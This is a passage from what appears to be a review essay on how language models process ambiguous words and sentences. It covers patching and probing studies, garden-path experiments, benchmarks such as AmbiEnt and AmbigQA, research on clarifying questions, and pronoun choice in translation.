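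In all three models, the two states of a word were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, but the predictions kept diverging through the last layers. In GPT-2, the average KL divergence between the predictions rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late layers.

Scott and colleagues then patched the models, replacing a word's state in one sentence with its state in the other. They counted how many of the ten most likely next words after the swap were also among the ten most likely for the sentence the state came from. The table gives the distances and overlaps for words with unrelated senses. The distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models. The overlaps are for swaps in one direction, and swaps in the other gave similar results.

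| Model | Distance between states (early, middle, late layers) | Overlap after the swap (early, middle, late layers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 34%, 79%, 97% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 28%, 73%, 95% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 23%, 66%, 95% |

The 95% is not very surprising. A causal model predicts the next word from the final state of the current one, so a swap in the final layer has to carry over the whole prediction. The early swaps are more informative because most of the prediction still followed the original sentence, which suggests that the later layers worked out the word's sense again from the surrounding words.

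Two states can become more alike by cosine distance while the predictions from them become less alike. Cosine distance treats all directions the same, but a small change in a direction that strongly affects the scores of candidate words can change the predictions more than a large change in another direction. The prediction step turns each score into a probability by exponentiating it, so a difference of 5 in a score changes the odds by a factor of about 150.

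This weakens some conclusions drawn from late layers. Başar and colleagues added up the last four layers to build their sense prototypes for "may" and "must", so their scores may understate how well the models separate the senses. Madureira and colleagues found that GPT-2's last states were practically the same for garden-path sentences and their clear versions, but on this evidence, its predictions may still have differed.

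The study has two weaknesses. Some of its sentence pairs, such as the one containing "I need a pen for pigs", put the clue after the ambiguous word, so the model's state at "pen" must be identical in both sentences. That pair still passed the researchers' check that the two sentences lead to different predictions, probably because they made the check at a later word. It is also unclear which word some of the other measurements describe.

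The other weakness is the control. Scott and colleagues compared ambiguous words in Llama with words like "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The distances for "cat" were smaller (0.22 in the middle layers, against 0.55 for ambiguous words). But the two "cat" sentences contain the same words, while the sentences for an ambiguous word have little in common. Using one sense of "bear" in two unrelated sentences would have shown how much of the distance comes from the sense and how much from the rest of the sentence.

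### Adding ambiguous words on purpose

Researchers seldom know how often each sense of a real word appears in a model's training data. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, avoided this problem by inventing words. They merged pairs of unrelated words in a collection of recipes and a collection of simple children's stories, so that "structure" and "marmalade", for example, became "structalade". In other versions, they merged words of the same kind, such as "mango" and "papaya", into a general term, "papango". They trained small six-layer GPT-2-type models from scratch on each version, with up to 50 invented words.

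In the versions used to study disambiguation, half of the occurrences of the original words remained. The researchers could therefore give a model "This is another structalade, like the other marmalade" and compare it with a neutral sentence that ended in "like the other one". They measured the hidden state at the end of the sentence, since the state of "structalade" itself can't change, and calculated

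shift = cos(*x*₁, *y*) − cos(*x*₀, *y*)

where *x*₁ is the state after the sentence with the clue, *x*₀ the state after the neutral sentence, and *y* the state after "This is another marmalade, like the other one". They averaged the shifts for the two senses. A positive value means that the clue moved the model towards the sense it pointed to.

This shift appeared in the middle layers for the ambiguous words, but the states hardly changed for general terms like "papango". Regneri and colleagues conclude that the models disambiguate ambiguous words but leave general ones unspecified, which would make sense, since "papango" has one meaning that covers both fruits. They acknowledge that the two fruits may be too similar for a shift to show.

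The ambiguous words also cause a problem, because the sentence with the clue contains "marmalade". Its final state could move towards the marmalade sentence even if the model doesn't connect "marmalade" to "structalade". Running the test with an ordinary word, as in "This is another spoon, like the other marmalade", would separate the two effects.

In neutral sentences, which gave no clue to the meaning, the model's states for the ambiguous words were closer to those for whichever original word had been more frequent. This is good evidence that a model's default reading follows the frequency of the senses in its training data. Studies of "may" and "must" had to infer this link from other texts.

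### Two readings of an unfinished sentence

Structural ambiguity is harder to trace, because no single word has two meanings. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) uses unfinished sentences such as "After the politician signed the bill". If "the bill" is what the politician signed, a comma should come next. If it starts a new clause, "was" is a possible next word. The difference between the probabilities of the comma and "was" indicates which reading the model favours. Hanna and Mueller also tested sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", where the choice is between a full stop and "was".

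Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders to find out what produces the preference. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise. They estimated how much the preference would change if they set each feature to zero, kept the features with the largest effects, and labelled them by looking at the texts that activated them most strongly.

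Most of this work was on Pythia-70m, a very small model with 70 million parameters. Many of the features detected just one word, such as "the". But in the upper layers, some responded to the objects of verbs, some to the subjects of clauses, and others to places where a clause could end. When the researchers switched the object features off and the subject features on, the model's preference for the comma reversed. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

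On average, more than half of the features for each reading were active on the ambiguous openings, so the model hadn't settled on one structure. This agrees with Aina and Linzen's sampling experiments, in which GPT-2 often completed the same opening in two different ways. However, the selected features leave out many important ones. On a scale where 1 means that they reproduce the model's preference exactly, they scored 3.48 for the politician sentences and 0.20 for the guitarist sentences.

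Hanna and Mueller then asked language models questions about complete garden-path sentences, such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled". Pythia-70m gave the same answer to every question, so they used Gemma 2 2B, which answered 83% of the questions correctly for one type of sentence and 71% for the other. They looked for the features behind its answers and compared them with those behind its choice of next word. The overlap was 0% for the guitarist type and 0.2% for the politician type.

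Changing the features for subjects and objects hardly affected Gemma's answers. The features that did matter mostly made "yes" or "no" more likely in general, and some of them responded to phrases like "Of course". So Gemma did not appear to answer by repairing its earlier analysis of the sentence, and the researchers found no sign that it built a new one. The feature list misses so much that it could also have missed some of the overlap, but the failed attempt to change the answers supports the same conclusion. This is a small model from 2024, and a larger one might arrive at its answers differently.

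### What an abandoned reading leaves behind

If a model keeps the old state of "the deer", later text may still draw on it. A 2006 experiment found something similar in people. When completing a fragment such as "While the nurse washed…", they were more likely to give the verb an object after reading a garden-path sentence (33.6% of completions) than after reading a version with a comma (29.1%). In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding tested whether the same happens in 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters.

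After each garden-path sentence, Ding compared the probabilities of two continuations that differ only in where the comma goes:

*L* = ln P("While the nurse washed the baby,") − ln P("While the nurse washed, the baby")

A higher value means the model is more likely to treat "the baby" as the object of "washed". The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. An increase of one nat multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.72, and one nat equals 1.44 bits.

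A garden-path sentence could raise *L* for reasons unrelated to the abandoned reading. It lacks a comma, so the model might expect the writer to leave out the next one as well. It also contains a verb that can take an object, which might make another object more likely. Ding controlled for both by using four versions of each sentence:

| | Verb that can take an object | Verb that can't |
|---|---|---|
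| No comma | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. |
| Comma | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. |

The leftover effect of the abandoned reading is then

(*L* hunted, no comma − *L* slept, no comma) − (*L* hunted, comma − *L* slept, comma)

Only the top-left sentence leads a reader to take "the deer" as an object and then abandon that reading. The subtractions remove the separate effects of the verb and the missing comma.

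On the main set of sentences, the leftover effect was positive in all 22 models tested and averaged 0.72 nats. This roughly doubles the odds of choosing the object version, so a model that would otherwise choose it 20% of the time in a two-way choice would choose it about 34% of the time. The effect was 76% as large as that of a sentence in which the deer really is the object ("While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods"). It was smaller on a second set of sentences (a median of 0.36 nats) and larger on a third (1.05).

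Two further controls gave less clear results. Ding replaced "the deer" with "they", which can't be an object, and estimated that about two thirds of the effect requires a possible object. Ding also tried "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", which contains "hunted the deer" even though the deer can't be the object. This sentence usually produced only 12% of the effect, but it produced 45% in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model, so a good part of the effect there may come from the string of words alone.

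The comparison with people also depends on the controls. Ding had 12 models write their own completions and found that, with the controls, garden paths made completions with an object 5 points more common on average. With the simple comparison used in the 2006 human experiment, most of the Llama and Qwen models showed the opposite. After a garden path without a comma, up to 29% of the completions were also garden paths without a comma, and these count as completions without an object. People in the 2006 experiment spoke their answers, so their completions had no punctuation.

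#### Where the leftover effect comes from

The model computes its state for "the deer" before it processes "ran", when the object reading is still the likely one. Its states for "ran into the woods" come later and can reflect the correction. Ding used patching on nine models to find out which of these states the model uses when it processes later text. In one test, Ding replaced the states of "the deer" with those from the version with a comma, where the deer is the subject from the start. In the other, Ding replaced the states of "ran into the woods" in the same way. The table gives the share of the leftover effect that remained in six of the nine models.

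| Model | "The deer" replaced | "Ran into the woods" replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 65% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 28% | 103% |
| Qwen3 8B | 71% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1% | 194% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 189% |

In the two largest models, replacing the states of "the deer" removed almost all of the effect, although as much as about 22% of it could have remained. Replacing the later words nearly doubled the effect, which is expected if those words carry the correction and normally offset part of the abandoned reading. Model size isn't the only factor, since Qwen3 8B kept more of the effect than the smaller Pythia 1.4B.

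A swap might also disrupt the model because the new states come from a different text. Ding checked this by replacing the states of "the deer" with ones computed after an extra opening sentence, "It was a quiet morning", which leaves the object reading in place. Between 70% and 111% of the effect remained. In two models, replacing the states only in the upper half of the layers made no difference, so when processing later text, the model uses the abandoned reading from the lower and middle layers.

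The correction shows up more clearly in how models process later garden paths. In 21 of 22 models, Ding found that the more surprising "ran" was, the less the model expected an object in the next such sentence. Replacing the states of "ran into the woods" weakened this adjustment. A garden path therefore has two opposing effects on a causal model, and which one dominates depends on whether the researcher measures the text the model generates or its surprisal.

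Ding made predictions before running each confirmatory experiment and reports those that failed. Ding predicted that removing "the deer" would eliminate at least half of the effect in every model, but it did so in only seven of nine. Ding also tried to change the strength of the first reading with an earlier sentence about the man tracking the deer. This failed a check because the sentence raised the expectation of an object on average, but not reliably across items. The patching results are the strongest part of the study, but they mainly cover one type of English sentence.

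#### Corrections that don't erase

Abandoned readings may be a special case of a broader effect, in which corrected information still influences a model's predictions. Ding gave nine models texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", followed by "To confirm, the meeting is on". In the control, the first sentence said that the dinner was on Thursday, so the model saw the word in both cases. In eight of the nine models, the original statement about the meeting raised the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" by 0.6 to 2.3 nats more than the control did, a factor of roughly 2 to 10. This doesn't mean that the models answered "Thursday", because the odds can rise tenfold and still favour "Monday". The exception, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, shifted away from the original value.

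The old value reached the answer by different routes in different models. In most of them, blocking the answer's access to the first sentence made little difference, but blocking every later word's access to it removed the effect. The words in between, including the correction, had passed the old value on. In Llama 3.1 70B and two Qwen models, the answer depended more on direct access to the first sentence, as later text depends on direct access to "the deer".

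### Information a model holds and information it uses

Ding tested whether the leftover effect explains why models answer "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?", using ten models that answered simple control questions correctly. The models answered "yes" more often after the garden path than after the version with a comma, but the sentences that produced the most wrong answers weren't those with the largest leftover effect (the correlations ranged from −0.30 to 0.15). Both measures were reliable, so noise probably doesn't explain the mismatch. Together with the tiny overlap that Hanna and Mueller found in Gemma, this suggests that a model's next-word predictions and its answers to questions depend on different information from the same sentence.

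A hidden state can contain the right reading without affecting the output being tested. In a related case, Davis and van Schijndel found that verbs like "admired" changed a model's hidden states but not its choice of attachment. Similarly, a probe may detect from hidden states whether a sentence is ambiguous even if the model doesn't use that information. When a model fails to use context, it may never have computed the intended reading, or it may have computed it somewhere that doesn't affect the answer. Only an intervention can distinguish these two possibilities.

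A simple intervention would be to give a model the garden-path sentence twice. The second "the deer" would come after the first "ran", so its state could reflect the correct reading. If wrong answers became rarer, they would be partly caused by the model's inability to update the states of earlier words. If only the leftover effect of the wrong reading shrank, the wrong answers would need another explanation, such as a guess based on plausibility.

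## Sentences that the context does not settle

If a story never indicates whether the hunter or the poacher had the rifle, no reader can tell. A good response is to notice that both readings are possible and, if the difference matters, to ask which is meant. A model that can notice the ambiguity doesn't necessarily ask about it.

### AmbiEnt

The best-known test of whether models notice ambiguity is AmbiEnt, which Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*. Listing every meaning of a sentence is hard, so AmbiEnt pairs the sentence with a second one and labels how the two are related. The first may entail the second (if the first is true, so is the second), contradict it, or do neither, which is labeled "neutral". A sentence counts as ambiguous if its readings lead to different labels.

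AmbiEnt includes the pair "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" and "The cat was not hit by a car". If the speaker is worried, the cat may be fine, and the label is neutral. If "I'm afraid" is a polite way to break bad news, the label is contradiction. AmbiEnt gives both labels, each with a rewrite that has only one reading ("I'm worried…" and "I'm sorry to share that…"). When nine online workers had to choose one label for the original pair, seven chose neutral and two chose contradiction. With the rewrites, all nine chose neutral for the first and contradiction for the second. Across all the ambiguous examples they reviewed, the rewrites raised agreement from 0.12 to 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

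AmbiEnt has 1,645 examples, of which 35.2% are ambiguous. In a sample of the ambiguous ones sorted by type, nearly half were like "I'm afraid", where the meaning depends on what the speaker is using the words to do. A fifth involved a word with two senses, while sentence structure and scope each accounted for fewer than a tenth. The scores are therefore only weak evidence of how well models handle attachment or the scope of "every" and "a".

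Liu and colleagues ran three tests on the ambiguous examples. In the first, models saw four worked examples, then wrote out the readings of a new sentence with a label for each. Workers checked 50 answers per model. An answer counted as correct if most workers found every reading plausible and chose the same labels as the model. GPT-4 got 32% right, ChatGPT 18%, and the other four models 10% or less. The dataset's own readings passed a similar check 89.7% of the time. With only 50 answers checked, GPT-4's true rate could be between about 21% and 46%, still far below the dataset's rate.

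Even 32% may be too high, because a model can pass the check by adding words that force the right readings, without identifying what is ambiguous. For example, "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams" can mean that he ignores her advice so that he can follow his dreams, or that following his dreams is her advice. ChatGPT repeated the sentence and added "and therefore does follow his dreams" for the first reading and "does not" for the second.

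The second test gave models a possible reading of a sentence and four statements to judge as true or false: that the sentence may mean this, doesn't necessarily mean it, cannot mean it, and can only mean it. GPT-4 was right 63.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It judged all four statements correctly for 2.5% of the readings, fewer than the 6.25% expected from guessing. For 76% of the pairs of readings, it marked both "may mean" and "can only mean" as true for each reading. This would be expected from a model that checks whether a reading fits the sentence without considering the other one.

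The third test used next-word prediction. For each rewrite, the researchers had the model write 100 continuations, and then measured how much less likely those continuations were after the ambiguous sentence:

gap = average of [log P(continuation | rewrite) − log P(continuation | ambiguous sentence)]

A small gap means that the ambiguous sentence allows that reading. The comparison was the gap for a sentence with one noun swapped, such as "library" for "school". A model passed an example if every real reading had a smaller gap than the swapped sentence. FLAN-T5 passed on 81.0% of the examples and the other three models tested passed on 69% to 76%, compared with 32.8% for guessing. ChatGPT and GPT-4 couldn't be tested because OpenAI didn't provide the necessary probabilities.

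FLAN-T5 got none of its 50 examples right in the writing test, so a model's predictions can allow for readings that it can't describe. However, a model could pass the third test just by keeping track of the topic, because text that follows a sentence about libraries is unlikely after one about schools, whichever reading the model favours.

Later models have also done badly on AmbiEnt. Shore and colleagues gave 62 of its ambiguous examples to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B and invited them to answer "ambiguous", but neither ever did. When the prompt told the models to stop and consider whether they had enough context, GPT-4o detected 21% of the ambiguous examples and Llama detected 2%.

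Newer models do better with more help. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on business problems. The prompt listed the types of ambiguity and told the models to find exactly three, though users don't normally tell a model how many ambiguities their request contains. All four models scored above 0.93 out of 1 on two of the types, including imprecise definitions, but their results on the other types varied widely.

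### Asking a model and probing it

Small changes to a sentence can add or remove a reading, so they are a good test of whether a model detects ambiguity or only recognises famous examples. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) turned 40 ambiguous sentences, including "The man saw the woman with the telescope", into 1,529 by changing the word order or replacing words. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps both readings. Replacing it with "book", chosen at random, or "gyroscope", chosen because it rhymes, leaves only the reading in which the woman has the object, because people don't use either one to see.

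The researchers used eight prompts to ask four open models with about 7 billion parameters whether each sentence was ambiguous. One set contained sentences with two possible structures, about half of which were still ambiguous after the changes. On that set, Mistral was right 36% of the time, Qwen 2.5 44%, Llama 3 46% and Gemma 53%. Gemma scored highest only because it answered "yes" almost every time. On AmbiEnt, the other three scored between 64% and 70%, but about 65% of AmbiEnt's examples are unambiguous, so a model that always answered "no" would score about the same.

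Replacing a word with a synonym didn't always make the task harder. Most models erred most often after random and rhyming replacements, often because they still called the sentence ambiguous after the change had removed a reading. When the researchers asked for the readings themselves, models sometimes gave those of the original sentence, even though a synonym had replaced one of its words. This suggests that the models partly relied on memory of a well-known example.

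Some of these errors are debatable. "The man saw the woman with the book" has two grammatical structures, and a reader needs world knowledge to choose between them. The human annotators used this knowledge and agreed on nearly all such sentences, but a model that calls the sentence ambiguous is right about the grammar.

Karamolegkou and colleagues also trained probes to tell ambiguous from unambiguous sentences using the models' hidden states. From the fifth layer on, probes on the last noun or the final punctuation mark were right at least 90% of the time, far more often than the models' own answers. The researchers conclude that the models contain information about ambiguity but don't use it effectively.

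The probes may have learned something simpler than ambiguity. The researchers trained and tested them on 142 variants of the telescope sentence, in which the last noun largely determines the label. A probe can succeed by recognizing whether that noun is something people see with, which takes some world knowledge but no comparison of readings. Probes on the first noun and the first verb were also right 60% to 70% of the time. These models are causal, so the last noun can't have affected those states, and any success there must come from the proportion of ambiguous sentences or from other words the researchers changed. Training the probes on the telescope sentence and testing them on a different one, such as the hunter sentence, would show whether they detect ambiguity more generally.

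### A direction for ambiguity

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, went further and tried to change a model's judgments. They took ambiguous sentences and their rewrites from AmbiEnt and calculated the average difference between the hidden states:

*v* = average of [*h*(ambiguous sentence) − *h*(rewrite)]

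The result is a vector, *v*, that points from "clear" towards "ambiguous" in the space of hidden states. The researchers calculated one for each of four types of ambiguity at every layer. They then added a multiple of *v* to the model's hidden states or subtracted it, asked the model whether a sentence was ambiguous, and measured how the odds of "yes" changed. If *v* tracks ambiguity, it should affect the answers more for ambiguous sentences than for their rewrites. It did in the lower-middle layers, though the effect was weak.

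In one of their examples, this kind of steering made a model treat a clear question as ambiguous. Llama 3.3 70B correctly classified a question about when "the current Dalai Lama" was born as unambiguous. After the researchers added the direction, its output described the question as slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title, even though "current" rules out all but one of them.

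Nikas and colleagues mainly wanted better confidence estimates. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Ambiguity can damage calibration, because a model may be confident in the answer to one reading and ignore the others. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on ordinary questions and penalised changes to the hidden states that fell outside the four ambiguity directions:

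loss = (1 − *λ*) × answer loss + *λ* × |change outside the directions|²

Here *λ* is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Training mostly teaches the model the answer when *λ* is low, and mostly keeps changes within the ambiguity directions when *λ* is high.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, many of which have several readings. A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration error of 0. Answer quality measures word overlap with the reference answers and has a maximum of 1.

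| Method | Calibration error | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.554 |
| Adding the direction, no training | 0.458 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.127 | 0.628 |
| Fine-tuning with random directions | 0.136 | 0.614 |
| Fine-tuning with ambiguity directions | 0.090 | 0.596 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 0.416 of the total improvement of 0.453. The ambiguity directions reduced the error a little further but slightly lowered answer quality. They also did better than random directions on two multiple-choice tests, so they contribute something. Nikas and colleagues acknowledge that the directions may not represent ambiguity itself, and that they didn't compare them with directions for uncertainty or difficulty. The rewrites tend to be more explicit than the originals, so the directions may partly reflect how explicit a sentence is.

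### Models that answer first

A model that can recognise an ambiguous question may still answer it without asking what the user means. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous, but nearly always answered without asking for clarification when given the question itself. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, in up to about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

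The gap is real, but the models recognised ambiguity less well than the paper's title suggests. Most of them also labelled many unambiguous questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from overusing that label. GPT-4 tended to underuse it and recognised only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous questions. All ten models are at least a year and a half old.

Instructions can easily make a model treat clear sentences as ambiguous. On the pronoun sentences of AmbiCoref, Shore and colleagues found that one prompt made GPT-4o detect 99.6% of the ambiguous cases but answer only 5.2% of the clear ones correctly. People scored 78% on the ambiguous cases and 77% on the clear ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had the same problem, scoring 73% and 42% with its more balanced prompt.

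Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied whole conversations of up to ten turns in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*. They simulated a user who has one reading in mind and reveals it only if the model asks about it or answers according to a different reading. If the model asks about something the user doesn't care about, the user replies "Please proceed with your best judgment".

The tasks came from three collections: AmbigQA, Ambrosia (requests for information from a database) and nvBench 2.0 (requests for charts). Models received no hint that a request might be ambiguous. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer in the end, and the average number of wrong assumptions per conversation.

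| Model | AmbigQA: right | wrong assumptions | Ambrosia: right | wrong assumptions | nvBench: right | wrong assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 0.81 | 66% | 0.89 | 69% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65% | 0.88 | 53% | 0.89 | 69% | 1.17 |
| Phi-4 | 34% | 1.13 | 45% | 0.98 | 49% | 1.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 31% | 1.07 | 45% | 0.79 | 52% | 1.28 |

All four models usually tried to answer in the first turn. They tended to assume the best-known reading, such as the American version of a programme rather than the British one, or the film rather than the radio play. GPT-5.4 avoided both wrong assumptions and needless questions in only 32% of its conversations on AmbigQA, 36% on Ambrosia and 20% on nvBench.

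These numbers partly reflect how Dutta and colleagues built the test. They ran each request once for every possible reading, so 1,142 AmbigQA questions became 3,649 conversations. A model that always answers immediately and picks the same reading of a question every time will be right first time in at most 1,142 / 3,649 = 31% of them. GPT-5.4's 32% is therefore about the best that pure guessing could achieve. The same calculation gives 42% for Ambrosia and 33% for nvBench, so the models did worse than the best guesser on both. Real users don't intend each reading equally often. If nine out of ten people who ask about Annie mean the same film, guessing will work much better for them than this test suggests.

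The researchers then told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected an ambiguity. They also tried a prompt they had refined by reviewing 600 earlier conversations for mistakes.

| | No instruction | Told to ask | Refined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA: wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| AmbigQA: turns | 1.90 | 4.20 | 2.10 |
| AmbigQA: no missteps | 32% | 25% | 39% |
| Ambrosia: wrong assumptions | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
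| Ambrosia: turns | 1.84 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| Ambrosia: no missteps | 36% | 17% | 45% |
| nvBench: wrong assumptions | 1.16 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| nvBench: turns | 1.83 | 2.30 | 2.05 |
| nvBench: no missteps | 20% | 30% | 32% |

Telling the model to ask clarifying questions reduced wrong assumptions on all three collections, but it more than doubled the length of the AmbigQA conversations, and slightly fewer of them ended with the right answer (60% instead of 63%). The model often asked about things the user had already settled, or asked the user to confirm a reading it had correctly inferred. The refined prompt was a better compromise, but it came from conversations on the same three collections, so it may help less with other requests.

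Newer models do not always ask for clarification more often. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested three OpenAI models on a task in which one partner tells the other which piece to place. With pictures of the pieces, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns, but the later GPT-5.5 did so in only 6.2%. GPT-5 asked more often in turns where the worker in the original recording had placed the wrong piece (22.3%) than in other turns (11.1%). When the pieces were described in text, there was no reliable difference.

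### Does ambiguity depend on the model?

Tang, Tomov and colleagues argue in *What Is a Clarification?* (October 2026) that whether a model should ask a clarifying question depends on its knowledge. In their example, the answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. They define a question's world ambiguity as its number of correct answers, which is two here, and its model ambiguity as the number of those answers that a particular model can give. If a model can give only the 2016 answer, the question has a model ambiguity of one.

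Under their rule, a model should decline if it knows none of the answers, give the answer if it knows only one, and ask for clarification if it knows two or more.

To estimate how many answers a question has, Tang and colleagues have a model list possible answers, write a more specific question for each one ("Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?"), and answer that question several times. They keep an answer only if the model gives it consistently. This method found the known answers more accurately than competing methods in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, and it was most useful for small models. For GPT-5.5 on a carefully checked set of 100 questions, it scored 68.9 out of 100, while an older method scored 77.9.

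Tang and colleagues are right that a question is useless if the model can't do anything with the reply. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), an earlier paper that they cite, gives four conditions for a good clarifying question: the model can use the reply, a direct answer would have been wrong, the user can answer the question, and the model couldn't have found the right answer without asking.

But the rule works poorly in the central case. If a model knows only about Scarlett Johansson and the user means the 1967 film, a model that follows the rule will answer "Scarlett Johansson", which is wrong for this user and gives no sign that another reading exists. If a model knows that there are two films but not who was in the first, it should say which film its answer is about. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings that a model can recognise but not answer.

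The experiments don't test whether the rule helps users. Tang and colleagues count a question as ambiguous for a model if the model can give two or more of the correct answers, and they measure how well each method predicts that. Most rival methods did little better than chance, but their designers were trying to predict something else. A direct test would compare how often users get the answer they wanted under this rule and under a rule based on world ambiguity.

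Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) defend the opposite view in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, objecting that a definition of ambiguity tied to one model's knowledge can change with every update. They call a question ambiguous if its correct answers can't all be true under one reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because the answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the American state. "Where is the Colosseum?" isn't, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct under one reading. By this definition, 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods flagged as ambiguous are not ambiguous.

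The two views are easier to combine than they seem. Whether the user's words have several readings depends on the words and the world, while the model's knowledge determines which responses it can give. This distinction hardly matters for most sentences in linguistic tests. Any person or model that knows English can work out both readings of "The hunter killed the poacher with a rifle" without knowing any further facts.

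### When a question is worth asking

A simple calculation shows when to ask. Let *p* be the probability that the model's preferred reading is the intended one, *W* the cost of a wrong guess and *Q* the cost of a question. Guessing costs (1 − *p*) × *W* on average, so asking is better if

(1 − *p*) × *W* > *Q*

If the preferred reading is 90% likely, a clarifying question is worthwhile only if a wrong guess would be more than ten times as bad as asking. This assumes that one question resolves the ambiguity, but one was often not enough when Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) similarly proposes that a model should ask only when the reply would change the result.

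*CLARA* (2026) gives an example from cancer genomics, where researchers ask a system questions about patient data. One system caught every ambiguity that affected a result, but it interrupted the user needlessly 13 times. A rival interrupted much less often, but it answered one question without asking what the user meant, even though the result depended on the interpretation. The cautious system is the better choice if one such error does more harm than its extra interruptions, which numbered somewhat fewer than 13 because the rival also asked some needless questions. An error is probably that harmful in a published analysis, but not in a casual search. One missed question is too little evidence to estimate how often either system would fail in regular use.

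A wrong guess is also worse if the user doesn't notice it. Someone who asks about *The Jungle Book*, meaning the 1967 film, and gets the answer "Scarlett Johansson" may well realise that the answer is about another film. But if a user asks a database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the list of films won't show whether the model applied the budget to both genres or only to thrillers.

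Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, have the model list each reading of a request with its own answer, instead of guessing one reading or asking the user. They trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, with rewards for covering all the correct answers to ambiguous requests and for not adding extra answers to clear ones. On ambiguous requests from Ambrosia, a database test, the trained model gave every correct answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the same model without this training and 18.3% for a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. On a different database test that it hadn't trained on, it gave every correct answer 49.1% of the time.

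The method worked less well on questions about a passage of text. The trained model covered all the answers to 61.0% of the ambiguous questions, but only 40.7% of its answers to questions with one reading were correct. Users who asked a clear question would therefore often have to pick the right answer from a list.

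## What misreadings cost in practice

A reader can enjoy the hunter story without deciding who had the rifle, but a translator, an engineer or a judge often has to choose one reading of an ambiguous sentence. A wrong choice can go unnoticed because the result still looks fluent and complete.

### Translating into a language that forces the choice

In "It's been a while since I last went to the river. It feels great to finally see it", the final "it" refers to the river. The French pronoun must match the gender of the noun it stands for, and French has two words for "river", the feminine *rivière* and the masculine *fleuve*. The correct pronoun is therefore *la* or *le* depending on which noun the translation of the first sentence used, which can't be determined from the English alone.

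*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis, 2025) tested 12 models on items like this one. Each model received both English sentences, a French translation of the first and two of the second, and had to pick the correct translation of the second. Masculine and feminine nouns were equally common, so a model that always picked *la* would score 50%.

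With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o was right 90% of the time and GPT-4 was right 94% of the time. The calculation used for Winograd pairs gives context effects of 0.80 and 0.88. These are strong results, but the conditions were easy because the deciding noun was one sentence back and there were only two possible answers.

Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, tested something closer to translating whole documents. They had nine models with 7 to 13 billion parameters translate English into German and French, and supplied the five preceding sentences with their translations. In some runs they replaced this context with sentences from an unrelated document or with random tokens. For talks translated into German, the best model, EuroLLM 9B, had an automatic quality score of 86.3 with the correct context, 85.8 with no context, 85.7 with the unrelated document and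 85.2 with random tokens.

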